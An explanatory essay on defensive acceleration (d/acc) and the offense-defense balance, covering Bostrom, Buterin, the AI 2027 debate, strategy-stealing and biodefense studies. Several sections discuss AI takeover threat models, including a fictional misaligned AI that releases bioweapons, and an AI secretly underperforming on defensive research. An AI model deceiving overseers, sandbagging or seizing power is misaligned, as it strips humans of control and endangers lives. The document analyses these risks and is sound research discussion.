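# Defensive acceleration and its assumption of a contested offense-defense balance

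## What is defensive acceleration?

Defensive acceleration, usually written d/acc, is a strategy of speeding up inventions that protect people more than they help attackers. Its supporters also prefer inventions that spread power among many people. Typical examples are vaccines that any country can manufacture, software that resists hacking, and tools that help readers spot false claims. The strategy responds to the risks of new technology, above all engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It competes with proposals to halt dangerous technologies or put them under a single strong authority.

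The name "defensive acceleration" comes from Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, though most of the principle behind it was already two decades old. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for technological optimism. A month later, in *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) shared Andreessen's enthusiasm but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its size, and that pursuing profit will not by itself lead to the right direction.

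### The older idea

The philosopher Nick Bostrom started from the weakness of bans in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on dangers that could end humanity or permanently cripple it. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but it is useless against a machine that copies itself in the wild, because a single breach could end humanity.

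He argued that people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He called the resulting policy differential technological development, which meant delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, the building of objects atom by atom, it meant deploying defenses before many independent powers had the means of attack.

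Two of Bostrom's recommendations may surprise readers of Buterin. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, because it makes rules easier to enforce. He also wanted superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, to arrive early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that once it existed it could help against other dangers.

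Twenty years later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) offered the principle to research funders and regulators as an ordinary policy tool. Its model is climate policy, in which governments advanced low-emission technologies to curb the harm caused by other technologies. The paper names three kinds of technology worth advancing: defensive technologies such as vaccines, safety technologies such as better laboratory containment systems, and substitutes such as solar panels in place of coal plants. The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can also speed up or delay its arrival. The paper concluded that both are sometimes possible, and presented the principle as one perspective among several. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), changed the name but kept both conditions.

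Buterin describes d/acc to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, as a re-branding of differential technology development with more weight on liberal and democratic values. This description understates the difference. Bostrom was prepared to use surveillance and, as a last resort, a preemptive strike by a powerful state. Someone who takes d/acc's democratic values seriously has to find other ways to achieve most of what those measures were meant to do.

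### The letter and the four fields

The "d" in "d/acc" stands for several words, which Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, combines in the phrase "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". "Defensive" refers to technologies that make attacks harder or less harmful. "Differential" refers to how fast a defense develops compared with the threat it answers. "Decentralized" and "democratic" mean that people should not have to give a central authority more power in return for safety. Buterin's example of what he does not want is a medieval castle, which is excellent defense but makes everyone who shelters in it dependent on the lord.

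He first sorts defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He then divides atoms by scale, into large physical things and biology, and bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is.

Large-scale physical defense includes missile shields, but Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure deserves more attention than it gets. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than from the blast and initial radiation. He gives the example of Starlink, a satellite internet service that has helped keep Ukraine connected during the war with Russia.

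For biological defense, air filtration in buildings is probably the clearest example. A filter works against a virus that nobody has identified yet, and the people in the room don't have to do anything. Buterin's 2025 essay includes a short story about an outbreak in 2042 that shows how he expects filters to combine with other defenses. In the story, filters have already cut transmission everywhere. Pocket testers detect the new virus in the air, and about 60 percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. This is enough to bring the number of people each patient infects below one, and the outbreak dies out within two months, before most people have taken any drastic step. The story's numbers do not come from a trial.

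Cyber defense covers attacks where everyone agrees who the attacker is, such as when a thief breaks into a digital wallet. One defense is the security chip inside a modern phone. It runs a second, much smaller operating system, which can stay protected even when a hacker controls the rest of the device.

Buterin's fourth field is information defense, where each side of a dispute may sincerely believe that the other is spreading lies. His favorite tool is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X (formerly Twitter) attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm favors notes that people across the political spectrum approve, rather than the most popular ones. He concedes that "defense" is a stretch for some related tools, such as Pol.is, which helps a divided community find points on which it already agrees, even when there is no attacker. "Epistemic tools" is a better name for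 all the tools that help people judge what is true and reach decisions.

Buterin admits that the line between offensive and defensive technologies is blurry. He classifies nuclear weapons as favoring offense and nuclear power as neutral, and he accepts that a technology can play different roles over different timescales. He doesn't think this invalidates the principle, just as disputes about taxes don't invalidate the idea of freedom. That seems right, but funders still have to decide which projects to support, and a program that finds software flaws is equally useful for fixing them and for breaking in.

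### Mountains and steppes

One argument for defense is that it saves lives and protects property. Buterin also makes the political argument that free and open government is more likely to survive where defense is easy, which explains why he ties defense to decentralization.

Buterin's main example is Switzerland, which leaves much of its power to its cantons, settles major questions by referendum, and has a president whom many residents could not name. He credits the country's survival, despite this loose organization, to skilled politics and to the Alps. He makes the same point about Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where, according to the anthropologist James C. Scott, whole societies lived for centuries outside the reach of any state. The sea gives island nations similar protection. The Eurasian steppe, by contrast, is open grassland with few natural barriers, and Buterin regards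 its political history as the opposite of a utopia.

Where attack is easy, people live under constant threat and have good reason to accept a protector, who may then stay in power permanently. Defensive technology would protect people artificially, as the Alps protect the Swiss. Better security on ordinary computers weakens the excuse for spying on everyone to catch a few hackers. If laboratories can produce a vaccine within weeks, governments have less reason to restrict people who might spread the disease.

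This evidence is thin. A handful of places that fit the pattern cannot establish a rule, and Buterin does not try to count the mountainous tyrannies or the free countries on plains. The mechanism is more persuasive than the cases, but it has limits. Mountains make an invasion harder without making it impossible, and they protect best against an invader who is not far stronger than the defender.

### What d/acc is against

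The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) remarked in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin's position can't be reduced to "stop", "slow down" or "go faster".

Without its preference for defense, defensive acceleration would be close to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants faster progress in every area. Buterin is quite sympathetic to e/acc. He thinks American drug regulators delay too many treatments, and that delaying progress in general by even a decade would do great harm. But he objects to the movement's indifference to what people build. He says people who are enthusiastic about military technology assume that the leading military power will reliably be on the right side, now and in the future. Spreading AI widely avoids dependence on one ruler, but in a world that favors attack, it leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe or to a self-appointed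 protector.

Others favor defense without decentralization. They would let a trusted body, perhaps an international consortium, control the most dangerous technologies on everyone's behalf. Buterin replies that the central body may itself be dangerous. He points to the World Health Organization, which was slow to acknowledge during the COVID-19 pandemic that the virus spreads through the air. He also ran a set of small online polls asking whether people would rather see one organization monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years. A majority chose the delay in all nine versions, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The consistency is striking, although followers of a cryptocurrency founder are not a representative sample of the public.

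The remaining alternative is to slow technology down. Buterin objects that delay leads to deaths and that, without total control, actors who cheat get ahead. He grants that restraint has worked in some cases, citing nuclear nonproliferation as a success so far.

Buterin has since changed his position on this last point. The criticism of his first essay that he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety, who argued that building these defenses might be a fine plan with fifty years to spare, but that powerful AI could be three years away and superintelligence three years beyond that. Buterin accepted that in such a world someone must also slow the dangerous work. He proposed making people legally liable for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, building the capacity for a temporary pause on computing hardware. So d/acc now includes some measures to slow AI, though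 Buterin treats them as a way to buy time for the defenses.

### Who has taken it up

Balvi, Buterin's philanthropic fund, is the most direct attempt to put defensive acceleration into practice. It began in 2021 with a windfall in the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, and it funds work against airborne disease, including air-quality monitoring, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests, and vaccines. Balvi requires grantees to make their work open source so that anyone can copy it.

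One of those grantees, the Indian company PopVax, had manufactured a batch of a broadly protective COVID-19 vaccine for clinical trials by March 2026, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push*. The company expected to begin the trials in Australia within months. The report rests largely on social media posts by Buterin and PopVax's founder, so it is decent evidence that the batch exists but no evidence that the vaccine works.

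Entrepreneurs First, a London investment firm that helps people start companies, gave the idea a more commercial form. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, its co-founder Matt Clifford (2024) wrote that society can answer a dangerous technology by blunting the spear, through bans and regulation, or by strengthening the shield. He called better defensive technology "close to a free lunch." The firm offered each company it chose to back $125,000 for an 8 percent stake and another $125,000 on terms to be settled later. Microsoft gave that autumn's cohort cloud computing credits. In September 2026 the firm's application page advertised a general program for people who do not yet have a co-founder or an idea, and it is unclear whether a separate defensive program still exists.

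Clifford's version also focuses on defense, but he says much less about decentralization. He wanted tools for governments as well as citizens, and investors normally expect a company to own what it makes. Buterin regrets that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary, because he thinks secrecy reduces public trust in them. Supporters of defensive acceleration can therefore disagree about who should control the defenses.

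### Which attacker?

Buterin sees AI partly as a tool for human attackers, such as thieves, armies, terrorists and liars. But he also takes seriously the possibility that an AI system could itself be the attacker, and he thinks such a system could kill everyone.

A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It could be dangerous without hating anyone. Buterin repeats a standard argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with protection from interference, and that humans occupy the resources and are likely to interfere. The danger depends heavily on how far ahead of everyone else the system is. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world against all opposition.

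In 2023 Buterin conceded that his four fields did not yet deal with superintelligence, which he called the "big elephant in the room". His longer-term answer was to join human minds to machines, through brain implants and eventually more radical steps, so that people could keep up. The 2025 essay connects the defenses to the problem more directly. If an AI system tried to take over, cyber defense would help counter attempts to hack the world's computers, biological defense would help counter an engineered plague, and information defense would help counter a campaign of persuasion.

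*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategies for governing advanced AI, argues that d/acc could contain the worst misuse, or an AI system that has escaped control, only if defenses were good enough in every relevant domain, including against every weapon of mass destruction. It calls this "a very strong requirement" and is therefore pessimistic about relying on d/acc, though it allows that the approach may avert some risks in practice.

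The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different opponents. An air filter that ends an ordinary epidemic is useful even if a cleverer enemy could have found a way around it. But against a system that can choose among all routes of attack, the same filter blocks only one. Whether d/acc is a good strategy therefore depends on who the opponent is and how strong they are, which the name doesn't specify.

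## Why does the strategy depend on a contested balance?

Anyone who pays for air filters or safer software is betting that a dollar spent on protection achieves more than a dollar spent on attack. Political scientists have argued about that assumption for decades, with armies and borders in mind. They use the term "offense-defense balance" for how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. In their theory, a good defense protects reliably only against an opponent of roughly similar strength, a condition that supporters of d/acc rarely state.

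### Measuring the balance

The standard account of the offense-defense balance comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who tried to explain in 1978 why states that only want to be left alone still end up in arms races and wars. One state buys weapons to feel safer, its neighbor cannot be sure of the motive and buys weapons too, and both end up less safe. Jervis argued that this problem is less severe when defense has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to protect and hold land than to destroy the other side's army and take its land. The problem also eases when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

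He divided the balance into a question about money and a question about timing. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The answer largely determines whether an arms race levels off. Suppose fifty cents of defense offsets a dollar of offense. If one state adds $100 million to its forces, its neighbor can restore its own safety with $50 million, the first state answers with $25 million, and the additions never total more than $200 million. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, the additions run $100 million, $120 million, $144 million and keep growing. The second question is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or absorb the blow. If the first blow decides the war, a government that fears attack has a reason to strike early.

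In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) expressed the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. At a ratio of 3, an attacker has to spend three dollars for every dollar the defender has spent.

The defense holds only while the attacker's advantage in resources is smaller than the ratio. At a ratio of 3, a defender can hold out against an attacker with twice its resources, but not against one with five times its resources. The defensive half of d/acc tries to raise the ratio, and the decentralizing half, if it works, keeps the gap in resources small. Jervis also needed both conditions. He thought aggression would become next to impossible if defense had a large enough advantage and the states were about the same size.

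In a contested balance, no actor can defeat all the others, so attacks succeed only in part and defenders can respond and learn. In the single-winner case, one misaligned system, or several acting together, can defeat every defense at once. D/acc can move the world some distance from the single-winner case toward a contested balance, but how far depends on how quickly the strongest actor's lead is growing.

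Defensive advantages protect whoever holds the ground, including someone who has just seized it. In the First World War, the strength of the defense made it very hard for Britain and France to push the German army out of France. Similarly, software that nobody can break into would protect a misaligned system that had already taken control of it.

Critics of offense-defense theory complained that its users had never agreed on a definition of the balance and could not measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann replied that the critics exaggerated the difficulty, which seems fair for armies. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda applied four indicators derived from Glaser and Kaufmann's work to Taiwan's use of drones against China. They concluded that drones can help Taiwan by wearing down an invader and complicating its supplies, but only if Taiwan buys them economically, can keep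 producing them and adapts its military doctrine. Even when the contest is over a definite piece of land, then, the balance depends on what people do with the technology.

A computer virus or a rumor takes no territory, so researchers have to measure the offense-defense balance in some other way. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several possible measures, including the propensity to attack, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of attacking. These can move in opposite directions. If every bank moved its accounts to one very secure provider, break-ins would become rarer, but the worst possible break-in would become much worse. The paper recommends asking whether and how AI will shift the balance. It concludes that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, since people should push it toward defense in either case. *Considerations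 Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers AI's effects on society as a whole, describes the balance as unclear and often contentious.

Asking only about the shift in the balance works for a funder comparing proposals, who needs to know which would help defenders most. It is much less useful to a government deciding whether better defenses would let it do without limits on AI. The government needs to know how strong those defenses would end up, and nobody can currently tell it. The direction of the shift can also be misleading. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) built a formal model of rival states in which a larger advantage for offense can sometimes lead to better outcomes. Applying this result to epidemics would be a stretch, but it is a reason not to treat every shift toward defense as an improvement.

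### Has technology ever moved the balance?

If the balance hardly ever moves, d/acc is a waste of effort and much of the fear of AI-assisted attack is misplaced. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok makes a similar argument. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, and a terrorist's phone now has more computing power than everything IBM had produced by then. Someone told this in the 1970s would probably have predicted an upheaval in computer security. Yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the world, and no country has gained a decisive advantage. The cost of reading a human genome has also fallen, by six orders of magnitude, without a noticeable change in biological attacks.

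Tabarrok's evidence includes a chart of deaths in war per head of population from 1400 to 2013. The rate swings widely from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, even though weapons changed from swords to airstrikes. He tentatively suggests that this is because nearly every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold what he conquers and a hacker has to protect his own machines, so a technology that makes attacking easier both helps and hurts the same people.

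Readers who replied to him objected that technology has plainly moved the balance at times. Castles favored defenders until cannons could knock them down. Machine guns and barbed wire favored defenders in the First World War, and tanks later favored attackers. They also thought deaths in war were a poor measure, because both sides change their plans when the technology changes. For example, a government that expects to lose may give in without a fight, which keeps the death toll low even though attack has become easy. Averages across states are also a poor guide to individuals. One reader pointed out that rapid-fire weapons have enormously increased the number of people a lone gunman can kill in a given time.

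The critics seem right that technology shifts the balance between offense and defense. But Tabarrok has a point that enormous changes in tools have often produced surprisingly small changes in total harm, and anyone who predicts that the next tool will cause a catastrophe should explain why it will be different. He allows that AI might be different, or that some threshold may lie ahead, but he wants a lot of evidence before accepting either.

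One reason it might be different is that his history consists entirely of contested balances. The wars on his chart involved many powers, each with something to lose, and most of the losers' neighbors survived to adapt. That record cannot show what happens when one side can finish the contest, and no one would survive to record such a case. His explanation also only partly fits a misaligned AI system. Such a system would have data centers and power supplies to protect, but pathogens could not infect it, so it would have nothing of its own to defend in a biological attack.

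### Twenty attacks

How good a defense has to be depends on how much harm one failure would do. If a defense stops each of twenty independent attacks with a probability of 90 percent, two get through on average. If the targets are hospital computers, two successful attacks are bad but tolerable, and engineers can study how the attackers got in. If people could not survive even one successful attack, the relevant number is the chance that at least one succeeds, which is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. The same defense then leaves them with roughly a one-in-eight chance of survival.

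| Share of attacks the defense stops | Average successes in twenty attacks | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 88% |
| 95% | 1 | 64% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 2% |

Raising the share of attacks stopped from 90 to 95 percent halves the harm from survivable attacks, but it cuts the chance that an unsurvivable attack gets through by only about a quarter. To get that chance down to 10 percent, the defense would have to stop roughly 99.5 percent of attacks. People can therefore agree about how well a filter or a firewall works and still disagree completely about whether it is worth relying on.

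The calculation assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently, which real attacks often don't. Suppose instead that all the defenses run the same software, and that there is a 10 percent chance that it contains a fatal flaw. Then either all twenty attacks succeed or none does, though the average number of successes is still two. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several defenses fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier or a controller. This makes survivable attacks more harmful, because if twenty hospitals shut down in the same week, none can take the others' patients. For final attacks, the chance of disaster falls from 88 to 10 percent. But an attacker who can search for flaws in advance may wait to attack until one turns up, which makes the lower figure less reassuring.

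The calculation also assumes that the attacker can fail nineteen times and try again. A terrorist movement may be able to do that, but an AI system that loses its servers as soon as people catch it may get only one attempt. Against a 90 percent defense, that attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. Buterin relies on this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario of AI takeover. He argues that defenses do not need to guarantee victory, because a high probability of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking. This argument is reasonable for a system that has something to lose and expects punishment, but it is weaker for one that can wait for better odds or expects people to shut it down anyway.

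Defenders also learn from attacks they survive, so the 90 percent figure should improve as the attacks continue. When a successful attack would be final, they can learn only from failed attacks that they notice.

### The weakest field

A real attacker can choose among several kinds of attack, not just the one considered so far, and the defender has to spend money before knowing which one to expect.

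The computer scientist Wei Dai raised this problem in response to Buterin's first essay, and Rob Wiblin put Dai's argument to Buterin in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Dai expected AI to speed up many lines of research at once. He argued that if just one of them strongly favored attackers, it might cause human extinction, however well the others turned out.

Buterin replied that one bad field does not amount to failure, because strong fields can compensate for weak ones. He said that cannons favor offense and made castles useless, but that it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favors offense more than it did a thousand years ago. A commenter on a discussion forum did not see how one field could compensate for another, since secure computers do not stop a pathogen and vaccines do not stop a hacker. The commenter also thought that modern warfare obviously favors offense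 if one counts nuclear weapons.

Who is right depends on whether the attacker has to get past the defenses in both fields or can pick one. Suppose cyber defenses stop 90 percent of attacks and biological defenses stop 60 percent. A terrorist who already has a laboratory and a pathogen faces only the biological defenses, so he succeeds 40 percent of the time, even if cyber defenses improve to 99.9 percent. An AI system that has no laboratory must first break into one electronically. If the two steps are independent, it succeeds 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 percent of the time, and raising cyber defense to 99 percent reduces that to 0.4 percent.

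Buterin's example is of the second kind. He said that fixing cybersecurity would rule out every scenario in which a superintelligence wins by hacking. That is true and valuable, but the commenter's objection still applies if the AI system can get into the laboratory another way, for instance by paying or persuading a technician. Strong defenses in some fields therefore compensate best for weak defenses in others when the attacker has few options. A much more capable attacker would probably have more options, so the strong fields would help less when the stakes are highest.

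Having the better AI does not always help defenders either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example that even a very capable program for predicting protein behavior may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. The paper adds that the problem may be worst in fields that approach a ceiling, where better models no longer perform much better. In those fields, defenders cannot count on staying ahead, and the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favors attack or defense. Other researchers have studied how that can change as both sides invest more, which matters especially for software.

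### The race ending of AI 2027

Buterin gave his fullest statement of what his strategy needs in an argument about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive and what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety, published it in April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander and several others. In its "race" ending, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, wrongly believes that it has made its AI safe. It does not slow down, because the United States is too worried about losing to China.

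An AI named Consensus-1 ends up running the world. For about three months it builds factories and solar panels across the prairies and icecaps, leaving humans alone. Then it decides people are in the way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and these spread silently until almost everyone carries them. A chemical spray then triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors, including those in bunkers, so no one is left to apply any lessons from the attack.

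Buterin doubts that AI will advance that quickly, but he put that question aside and objected that only the leading AI in the scenario becomes vastly more powerful, while everyone else's economy and defenses stay roughly the same. By 2029, the scenario has cures for cancer and even aging, and human minds can be uploaded. A civilization that can do this should be able to clean its indoor air and detect a new virus. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

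He argued that a sudden and total victory for the AI is much less certain than the story suggests, and that what people build beforehand affects the odds. He called his arguments speculative and did not predict that humans would win comfortably. He thought a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepted some of this. He agreed that real events would probably be messier than the story, which he and his co-authors had kept simple partly for length. He also agreed that a rival AI on humanity's side could foil any particular method of attack with careful preparation, but he did not expect such a rival to exist. He thought that once the first superintelligence is misaligned and both its company and the American government trust it, it is more skilled than its opponents and in a stronger position.

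### Buterin's three preconditions

Air filters and virus detectors save a population only if someone installs them nearly everywhere and keeps them running during the attack. Buterin says this requires three things. Local authorities, whether human or AI, must run physical security, including protection against disease and drones, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack and disable every other country's or city's defenses at once. Finally, it must not control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

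He thinks the first could go either way. Some countries have national police forces under strong central command, and others have local ones. If AI forces every government to rebuild its security, the result will depend on decisions made over the next few years. Governments might all lazily depend on Palantir, an American data-analysis company, or they might combine local development with open-source technology. He also rejects the common view that defending against hacking and persuasion is hopeless.

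All three preconditions concern who controls the defenses, not how well they work. A thousand cities could each have excellent virus detectors, but if one company updates the software in all of them, whoever controls that company can disable every detector at once. In Buterin's earlier essays, decentralization mostly protected people from their rulers. Here it also prevents a single break-in from compromising the defenses everywhere.

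This is also why he wants defenses that "armor the sheep" rather than ones that "hunt down all the wolves". Universal surveillance, which Bostrom was willing to use against dangerous technologies, is a defense of the second kind. A powerful AI that took control of it could use it against the people it was meant to protect, while an air filter in a classroom is much harder to turn into a weapon.

Kokotajlo shares the preference but doubts that people can always follow it. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armor wouldn't be feasible. He puts superintelligence in the same category and thinks the best strategy is to make sure that the most powerful AI systems at any given time are aligned. Weaker systems could perhaps be misaligned without disaster. He proposes international coordination over the development of advanced AI, which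 he thinks could work even if offense generally beats defense. If he is right about that, his proposal has an advantage over d/acc, but it requires a degree of cooperation between governments that d/acc was meant to do without.

### What the argument takes for granted

The three preconditions rest on some premises that Buterin does not list. One is that rival AIs are roughly equal in capability. In his example, the second-strongest AI can protect the buildings only if it is not too far behind the strongest. Buterin nearly says this when he writes that defense is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even somewhat keeps up.

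In the 80,000 Hours interview, he explained how parity could disappear. If the capabilities of every AI grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same, so a system twice as capable as its rival is still twice as capable after both have doubled. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. In the worst case, progress comes in jumps, and whoever makes the first big discovery can use it to make all the others before anyone catches up. Kokotajlo and the researcher Tom Davidson disagree about how many months of lead would be too many, but both accept that a large enough lead would defeat the strategy.

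The strategy also assumes that people have defensive tools the attacker does not control, because parity does not help if the second-strongest AI sides with the attacker. Buterin wants everyone to have a locally running AI that is explicitly loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski, commenting on the same exchange, saw this as the main weakness in Buterin's case. In the scenario, AI systems develop all the defensive technology, and the best of those systems belong to one coalition. If a defense threatened the takeover, the coalition could leave it undeveloped or produce a poor version.

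Davidson thought people might notice if the AI was holding back. If the company's staff wanted better defenses because they didn't want to die, they could ask their AI for the fifty most promising projects and have human experts draw up a separate list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. He admitted that a company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble, and that it was unclear how much it would help.

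Kokotajlo expected the evidence to be too weak to act on. The AI could fund many impressive defensive projects but leave out the few that would stop it, and reasonable people would disagree about whether the omissions meant anything. He compared this to the public's relationship with OpenAI. Outside experts could easily list reforms that would keep the company from gaining too much unaccountable power. OpenAI has not adopted most of them, and nobody treats this as proof of bad intentions. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, answered that the comparison understates the staff's power over their own AI. He thought they were more like a government and civil society together pressuring a company than like a few nonprofits.

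The disagreement narrowed when Kokotajlo accepted that a company whose whole staff wanted d/acc and distrusted the AI would be in a different situation. He had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI, with perhaps a few worried junior employees. Much therefore depends on whether leaders are suspicious of their best system before they have proof, and defensive technology does not give them that suspicion.

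Buterin also needs time to put his defenses in place. He concedes that many of his countermeasures are feasible but unrealistic to deploy quickly in the world of 2025, where large parts of government still run on pen and paper. He answers, correctly, that the scenario's world would work much faster, but the speed would come from AI, so his answer holds only if some capable AI is working for the defenders. Kokotajlo challenged him to write his own version of the scenario, with dates, and predicted that he would run into trouble with the AI tools meant to help people resist persuasion. Kokotajlo expected that nobody would be technically able to build them until 2028, and that by then the misaligned system might already be undermining anyone who tried. The challenge seems fair, because an argument that defenses will exist by 2030 is incomplete without an account of who builds them and when.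 Both men agree that longer timelines would help.

Finally, people have to learn from the attacks that fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, is skeptical that they do. When some people began to suffer delusions after long conversations with chatbots, he asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk them out of it. He added that even after COVID-19, governments did not shut down laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defenses. His skepticism goes a little too far, since computer security has improved a great deal by learning from break-ins. But his examples do show that people who survive an attack may not take the opportunity to improve.

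### The strategy-stealing assumption

Some of these premises have a more abstract counterpart in the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2019. Under this assumption, for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of influence. The name comes from game theory, where some proofs work by letting one player copy the other's winning strategy.

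If the assumption is true, starting positions matter a great deal. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people the other 99 percent. People can use each 1 percent they control in any way the AI can use its own, so they should expect to keep about 99 percent of the influence over the future. This requires only that people can do whatever the AI can do, not that defense be easier than attack. The assumption is therefore an attractive fallback for d/acc, because even in fields where the balance does not favor defenders, people might still keep most of what they have by matching the other side.

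Christiano also described ways the assumption could fail. The most obvious is that alignment may be hard. A misaligned AI can delegate to a more capable successor if it knows how to build one that shares its goals, but people cannot do the same unless they can build capable AI that does what they want. Another is that humans are fragile. They need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and an AI system does not, so it could wage war in ways that people could not. Persuasion may also favor the AI, which could talk people out of their goals while they had no comparable way to change its goals.

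Several of Buterin's proposals address these failures. Air filters and vaccines make human bodies less of a one-sided weakness, and epistemic tools do the same for human susceptibility to persuasion. But none of his four fields includes making capable AI trustworthy. Buterin explicitly supports that work but treats it as a separate good. Yet his scenario of a second-strongest AI fitting filters and sensors to the world's buildings depends on its success.

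## Can biological defenses hold against engineered pandemics?

Buterin's reply to the *AI 2027* ending relies mainly on clean air, fast tests and stronger immunity. All three slow a disease's spread, which epidemiologists measure with a reproduction number. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune or takes precautions. R is the same average once people have some immunity or protection. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1.

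In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin estimates that the measures together could divide R0 by 10 to 20. He suggests that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling infected people immediately to quarantine by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune defenses of the airways by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. These are rough guesses, and he cites no trial that measured them. He concludes that no existing airborne disease could keep spreading, not even measles. The low end of his range doesn't support this, because R0 for measles is often put at about 15. Dividing that by 10 leaves 1.5, and a disease can keep spreading when this number is above 1.

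### Who would attack, and does AI help them?

The biologist Kevin Esvelt set out a plan against deliberate pandemics in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. He wanted governments to delay attackers by keeping dangerous knowledge and materials from them, detect any outbreak early, and defend people by preventing infection.

Esvelt sorted possible attackers by what they want. Fewer than 25 states might study pandemic weapons, and he thought deterrence could work on most of them. He worried more about "zealots", who want mass death and do not fear retaliation. His example was Seiichi Endo, a trained virologist who joined the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1987 and worked on its biological weapons program until his arrest in 1995. In 2022 Esvelt believed that no public information would let such a person reliably start a pandemic. He expected this to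 change once well-meaning scientists identified a suitable virus and published the result, so he proposed a treaty against the experiments that would identify one.

AI could weaken the delay by teaching laboratory skills to people who lack them. The best public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they spent eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the ordinary internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters for dangerous questions switched off.

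Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This null result is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval ranging from a reduction of about three-quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

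Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

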